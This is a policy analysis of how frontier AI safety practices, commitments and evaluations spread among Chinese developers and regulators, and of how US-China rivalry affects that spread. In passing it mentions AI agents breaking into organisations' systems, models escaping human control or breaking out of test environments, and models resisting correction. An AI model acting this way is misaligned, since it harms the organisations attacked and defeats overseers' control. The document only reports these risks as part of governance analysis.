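Ideas also spread from China. According to China Daily, the 2026 international report highlighted TC260's second governance framework and the safety commitments of 17 Chinese companies. This recognition may encourage Chinese officials to continue, but it could also give the companies credit abroad for a pledge that contains no risk thresholds.

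Concordia co-wrote the Shanghai framework and Z.ai's, and DeepSeek paid it to assess V4 Pro. Its involvement in all three makes influence easier to trace, but if they treat a danger in the same way, that may reflect the judgement of one small organisation more than a consensus across the industry.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's nearest counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) names eight founding institutions. They are Peking and Tsinghua universities; CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry; and four research institutes, namely Shanghai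 AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. None of the founders is mainly in the business of selling AI models, though Shanghai AI Laboratory builds them.

Singer and colleagues trace the association's origin to Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. Some Chinese scientists wanted an equivalent so they could join the same discussions. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several of them welcomed the idea in reply to the American physicist Max Tegmark. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and some set up websites claiming the role. A network emerged instead, so the government did not have to choose between them.

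The association has government support, as an official of the state planning agency confirmed in July 2025, but it lacks most of what the British institute has. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The association's website was only in English. Its name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The association did not test models itself, though several of its members did, and it is not known to have any power to demand a model before release.

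The association was still mainly a forum a year later. On 18 July 2026 it hosted more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants in Shanghai to discuss how to evaluate frontier models and recognise one another's safety standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace it as China's main body for AI safety governance. That organisation was established two days before the July meeting, but its agenda centres on training and infrastructure for developing countries, so the two may well coexist.

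China thus adopted the role of a safety institute without the capacity to carry it out, as Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict. Singer and colleagues are more hopeful and see the association as evidence that ideas about safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. Singer has some stake in that view because he convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts. He and his co-authors acknowledge, however, that Beijing probably supported the association mostly to gain a place in international discussions.

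A standards group may do more to carry the scientists' ideas to companies. Zhou Bowen chairs an AI safety group within TC260, the committee whose recommendations Chinese regulators use to judge chatbots. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). The vice-chairs come from a police research institute, two cybersecurity bodies and CAICT. If the group wrote a standard with tests for dangerous capabilities, companies would find it harder to ignore than a conference statement.

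### Copying commitments and system cards

Singer reports that the organisers of the Seoul Commitments approached Chinese companies directly because they had concluded that they needed companies from the world's second AI power. He does not explain why Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join at first, but he cautions that the others' absence does not necessarily mean they lacked interest.

Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge that shared some of Seoul's wording but not its thresholds. Keeping the general promises while dropping the part that could stop a release looks more like imitation than learning. But the companies may not have done the copying themselves, because CAICT and an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry organised the pledge. A company may have signed to follow its government or its domestic competitors rather than to imitate Anthropic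 or OpenAI.

According to Singer, a policy idea lasts longer in China if its supporters can give it Chinese roots, so Beijing often launches a domestic equivalent before or alongside an international agreement. It announced the Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. Chinese drafters therefore have a reason not to name foreign sources, so a search for citations will miss some of the borrowing.

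Imitation is easier to see in company documents. Tencent's system card for Hy4 uses the same format as American developers' cards, including outside evaluations of frontier risks. Chinese law did not require that format, and a document that foreign customers recognise helps Tencent look like a leading developer. Tencent could borrow the format and still test carefully, so the borrowing is little evidence of why it ran the tests.

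Chinese developers may also be copying one another. Between late October and early December 2026, Moonshot weakened Kimi's hacking skills, Tencent published its card, Z.ai's employees helped to write the open-weight framework, and DeepSeek published an outside assessment and a risk policy. But DeepSeek must have commissioned its assessment before it could read Tencent's card. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek's model appeared less than a week after the card, and testing a model for several severe risks takes longer than that.

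The companies also had shared reasons to act. AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems that summer, Beijing had proposed export controls on hacking tools in October, and officials announced plans for AI legislation in November. These events could explain most of the clustering, and rivalry may have affected how prominently each company announced what it had done.

### What developers say about their motives

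The most direct evidence on motives comes from *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), in which three contributors describe what they heard from developers, officials and researchers at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin reports that frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already found burdensome, and not as a research priority of their own. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were starting to pay it more attention.

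These impressions come from one observer's conversations with people he mostly does not name, and they predate the more cautious releases of that autumn. They do fit what the companies did next. Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent all took precautions against hacking, but none is known to have restricted a model because it might escape human control. Graylin likewise thought Chinese officials would be more open to cooperating against the misuse of AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks than to proposals about loss of control. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone he had noticed more discussion of cybersecurity in China.

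Several of the people Graylin met blamed American limits on advanced chips, arguing that a laboratory short of computing power is likely to cut corners on testing and that Washington would supply more chips if it really cared about safety. This argument is convenient for Chinese developers, who also want the chips for commercial reasons. It is plausible for long tests in which agents carry out complex tasks repeatedly, but a chip shortage is a poor excuse for skipping a public set of biology questions, which takes very little computing power compared with training a frontier model.

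In July 2026, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie said that security in AI comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, which would have hurt his company, so the remark was partly an argument against restrictions. A month later, Z.ai put a temporary barrier around GLM-5.3. More recently, Thorbecke reports, Tang said that AI systems able to improve themselves would require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for all the world". This statement has little obvious commercial benefit for Z.ai, so it is better evidence of real concern than the first, but it does not commit the company to anything.

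Thorbecke suggests that the Chinese state has a motive for AI safety that doesn't depend on foreign science. The Communist Party wants to keep control, so it has little reason to tolerate machines that could threaten its authority. If she is right, the state could push companies to guard against loss of control over AI even if IDAIS had persuaded neither officials nor developers. Companies would then be complying with the rules, as Graylin found they already do, but the rules would cover more of the severe risks.

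### Scientists and release decisions

Chinese research on severe risks grew well before company disclosure did. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the six months to May 2024, and attributed a substantial portion of them to 11 research groups. At that rate, Chinese researchers would produce 31 papers in just over two months, whereas nine leading companies had published safety results for only 31 releases in almost six years, by SemiAnalysis's count. The difference between a research paper and a safety result for a product is not enough to explain so large a gap.

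This is partly because different people do the two kinds of work. *ForesightSafety Bench* lists 21 authors, all affiliated with research institutes or a university and none with a company that sells models. Researchers gain from publishing an alarming result, but a company that publishes one may lose customers or attract regulators. Its managers have to weigh that risk against what they learned from the researchers.

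The institutes do not all agree on which risks matter most, either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very capable AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A company that followed its advice would address cyber misuse first, as Chinese developers have done.

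Shared vocabulary can also conceal disagreement. When Xi spoke about safety at the 2026 conference, a leading safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo, another observer there, that the remarks "could have been written by me". But people close to China's regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control over information. An official who speaks of human control may therefore mean keeping AI under the state's authority, while a researcher who uses the same phrase may mean preventing a model from resisting correction.

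Scientists would have more influence if companies gave them a formal part in release decisions. Even DeepSeek's new ethics committee has no outside members.

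## Does rivalry between the United States and China slow or speed the spread?

Rivalry has probably slowed the spread of frontier safety practices overall, mainly by giving companies in both countries a reason not to slow down alone. Chinese developers blame American limits on chips, but these do less damage because most tests for severe risks need little computing compared with training a model. Leading American developers have also weakened the promises that a Chinese company might have copied. On hacking risks, however, competition has probably helped, because powerful American models alarmed officials and pushed the two governments back into talks.

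### Do chip shortages explain the missing tests?

Chinese developers do face a shortage of advanced chips. People working on Chinese models told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones. Chinese developers therefore still train their best models largely on recent Nvidia chips, accessed through partners abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its chip limits, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

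A rough calculation shows how much of this scarce computing tests would use. By the rule of thumb applied earlier, training takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token. Running the finished model takes about two. The number of parameters cancels out, which leaves:

share of training computing = tokens processed in tests ÷ (3 × tokens used in training)

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the denominator is about 44 trillion. The test programmes in this table are invented, but their sizes are plausible.

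| Test programme | Tokens processed | Share of V3's training computing |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 written questions, each asked 10 times, at 2,000 tokens per answer | 100 million | 0.0002% |
| 1,000 attempts at agent tasks, at 10 million tokens each | 10 billion | 0.02% |
| 1,000 attempts at much longer agent tasks, at 100 million tokens each | 100 billion | 0.2% |
| The same long tasks, repeated on five versions of the model | 500 billion | 1.1% |

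Chips usually work less efficiently when a model is generating text than when it is training, and long tasks take more computing per token, so the true shares could be several times higher than estimated. At ten times the estimate, the largest programme would use about a tenth as much computing as the training run, and a company short of chips would notice that. The written questions would still use almost no computing.

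Chinese evaluators work under the same chip limits and test anyway. Concordia AI, for example, presumably has far fewer chips than Alibaba or ByteDance.

The developers have a better argument about staff and time. Graylin found that engineers spend much of their effort adapting models to Chinese-made chips, which leaves less time for other work. More chips would not speed up every test. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk and reports that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

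Beijing has also added to the shortage. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House China official, said in ChinaTalk's May 2026 conversation *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese regulators were stopping laboratories from buying Nvidia chips they wanted. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy under an American licence. Bessent has an interest in playing down American limits, but his account fits Gewirtz's.

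Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, offered another explanation in the same conversation. He said Chinese laboratories have so many regulatory obligations that they do not add voluntary tests for frontier risks, whereas American laboratories had few such obligations and put more effort into voluntary testing. This explains the evidence better than a chip shortage does, because a shortage would not explain the absence of tests that need little computing power.

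Supporters of chip controls can reply that a shortage also delays dangerous capabilities, which might justify the loss of testing. GLM-5.3 is a reason for caution here, because it got better at hacking without a new base model.

### Accusations and blacklists

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. The White House has since accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

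Suspicion that Chinese developers are copying American models makes it harder to share testing methods. Sheehan pointed out that learning to test for a capability can indirectly help a developer build it. An American company that suspects a Chinese rival of copying therefore has little reason to explain in detail how it tests its own models' ability to hack.

Trade blacklists create a more formal barrier. American evaluators can publish their methods for anyone to read, but they may need a licence to give unpublished software or technical help to a listed company such as Z.ai. G42, by contrast, could simply ask METR for advice on its framework. Graylin's Chinese contacts most often asked for removal from American lists, and they doubted that Washington would honour an agreement. He suggests conditionally removing a few less sensitive companies as a trial. Making published safety tests one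 of the conditions would give the companies a strong reason to run them, but Washington is not known to have made such an offer.

Researchers in the two countries have so far stayed in contact through workshops and the scientists' dialogues, but contact between the governments suffered more. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety after a meeting in May 2024.

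### Alarm and reputation

Anthropic's Mythos model helped end that freeze. According to Gewirtz, senior members of the Trump administration had openly mocked AI safety, but began to take it more seriously after Anthropic briefed them on the model's hacking ability. Sheehan had heard that some officials in Beijing considered Mythos just another cyber problem, while others seemed "pretty shook".

ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, argued that a Chinese laboratory nine months behind would still get a model like Mythos, and that criminals inside China could use it too. Only three months after that conversation, Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability. American progress had let Chinese companies and officials see this danger shortly before their own models posed it.

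Sheehan also expects Chinese regulation to widen. Beijing first controlled what people could say on the internet, then promoted the technology across the economy, and only later dealt with its other social effects. He thinks AI regulation is just entering that last phase. Alarm about hacking could lead regulators to address severe risks sooner, though he expects them to address effects on jobs as well.

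Rivalry can also make trust a selling point. Foreign buyers distrust Chinese developers more than American ones, so a Chinese developer may have more to gain from an outside assessment. Tencent and DeepSeek both published such assessments in November 2026, the same month a congressional report compared Chinese models to Huawei's equipment. The timing is consistent with this motive, but neither company is known to have cited it.

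The Chinese government also has a reputation to build. Roytburg (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Xi's talk of keeping AI under human control lets Beijing appear responsible, while Trump tells the United Nations that he rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. This probably makes it easier for Chinese officials to support safety work, but a government can appear responsible by giving speeches, without requiring any tests.

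### What Anthropic changed

While Chinese companies were becoming more interested in frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were retreating from their promises to pause. Some of these changes predate 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 clause about competitors applies if one of them releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind argued in its 2025 framework that some safeguards do much less for society unless other leading developers adopt them too.

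Anthropic made the clearest break on 24 February 2026. The table compares Version 2.2 (2025) of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with Version 3.0 (2026).

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels" | To carry out a set of company plans whatever competitors do |
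| Stricter safeguards for the whole industry | Not separated from the company's own duties | Recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
| Role of competitors | The main promise did not depend on them | Anthropic promises to stay in line with the recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so |

The difference is greatest for very capable models. One threshold in version 3.0 is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, full records of its AI development and a published report with outside review, but it does not promise to reach the level of safety it recommends.

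Anthropic kept its protections against its models helping people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. It also added reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The change therefore weakened its promise to stop but strengthened its promise to disclose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

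Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Tests had also proved less conclusive than the company expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the strongest security measures alone.

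These are serious arguments, and the old promise always left Anthropic free to revise its policy. The company had warned that it might do so if competitors did not accept similar limits. But it made the change before the problem occurred, writing that the situation in which a careful developer pauses and others race ahead "has not yet arisen".

It is hard to say how much of this comes from rivalry with China. Anthropic's announcement does not mention China, and the company's closest competitors are American. Rivalry with China may still have contributed indirectly. Anthropic complains that policymakers have come to put competitiveness ahead of safety, and competition with China is one of Washington's main arguments for doing so.

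### What would a late adopter copy?

A Chinese company that copied Anthropic's whole policy today would have to publish regular risk reports, which would be a large improvement on most Chinese disclosure. However, it could still make its strictest safeguards depend on what competitors do.

It could also copy only the convenient part. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, welcomes the reports and argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it will not keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

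That excuse would be especially useful to a company behind the frontier, which can nearly always point to a leading developer that has not shown restraint. A promise that applies only if the leaders show restraint will therefore rarely bind such a company.

DeepSeek's December policy mixes the two approaches. Its tiers depend on what competitors have already released. The policy also promises to withhold a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and press accounts don't mention any similar condition on that promise. On paper, the promise is firmer than the American ones, though DeepSeek's own committee decides what is acceptable.

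American developers have become more cautious than their frameworks suggest, so a company that copied only the frameworks would miss this change. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed training.

### The pacing proposal

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a worldwide effort to pace frontier AI development. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but he also warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world and asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

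Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times was harsher, but it does not represent an official government position.

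From Beijing's point of view, the proposal had the obvious flaw that China would be agreeing to slow down while remaining behind, since Amodei wanted to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Washington was not receptive either. Trump played down calls for a slowdown the day after the essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent later called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Each government can therefore cite the other as a reason not to slow down.

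Beijing rejected the plan, but TC260's framework of the same month covers several of the same dangers. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI thought Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. They differ most over who should slow down first and who should keep the chips.

### Talks between the governments

Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November. Each government published its own account of the meetings, and these accounts do not always match.

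| Meeting | Chinese government's account | US government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The leaders agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI | The two countries would set up a protocol on best practices, to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | The two sides agreed on a channel for AI incidents | The same channel, and a dialogue on risks and benefits whose next meeting would be by November |
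| Shenzhen, November | Xi called for coordination on AI risks and for human control; no agreement on AI recorded | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved in major military actions |

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the May meeting, and Bessent's remarks in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) give the American one. Neither government has published a protocol to keep models away from criminals and terrorists. Such a protocol would directly affect open-weight models, because anyone can download them. As the summit began, Sheehan said he had very low expectations of a grand bargain and recommended technical talks about testing instead.

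China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue, after Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. That morning Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control.

The two governments then announced the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. It is not known whether the dialogue met again by November, as planned.

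The Shenzhen agreement is the least certain. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the 19 November meeting, includes Xi's appeal for coordination but mentions no agreement on military AI. The claim of an agreement comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, which would be a much narrower limit. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Even if both governments keep to it, the agreement would not require a company to test a commercial model or delay its release.

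China also did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 9 November. The United States did not sign either, so China's absence is weak evidence that it is especially reluctant to join such agreements. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", and the text sets no common limits on risk.

The incident channel could matter more to developers if the governments agreed on what to report. Participants at a session in Shanghai in July suggested building on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 while they were adversaries. Under a similar agreement, the United States and China would need only a shared list of incident types, a common reporting form and a threshold for using it, even if their AI laws differed. Each government would also have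 to learn of incidents from its own developers. China's 2023 measures require companies to report illegal content, but that requirement would not cover a model that breaks out of a test environment.
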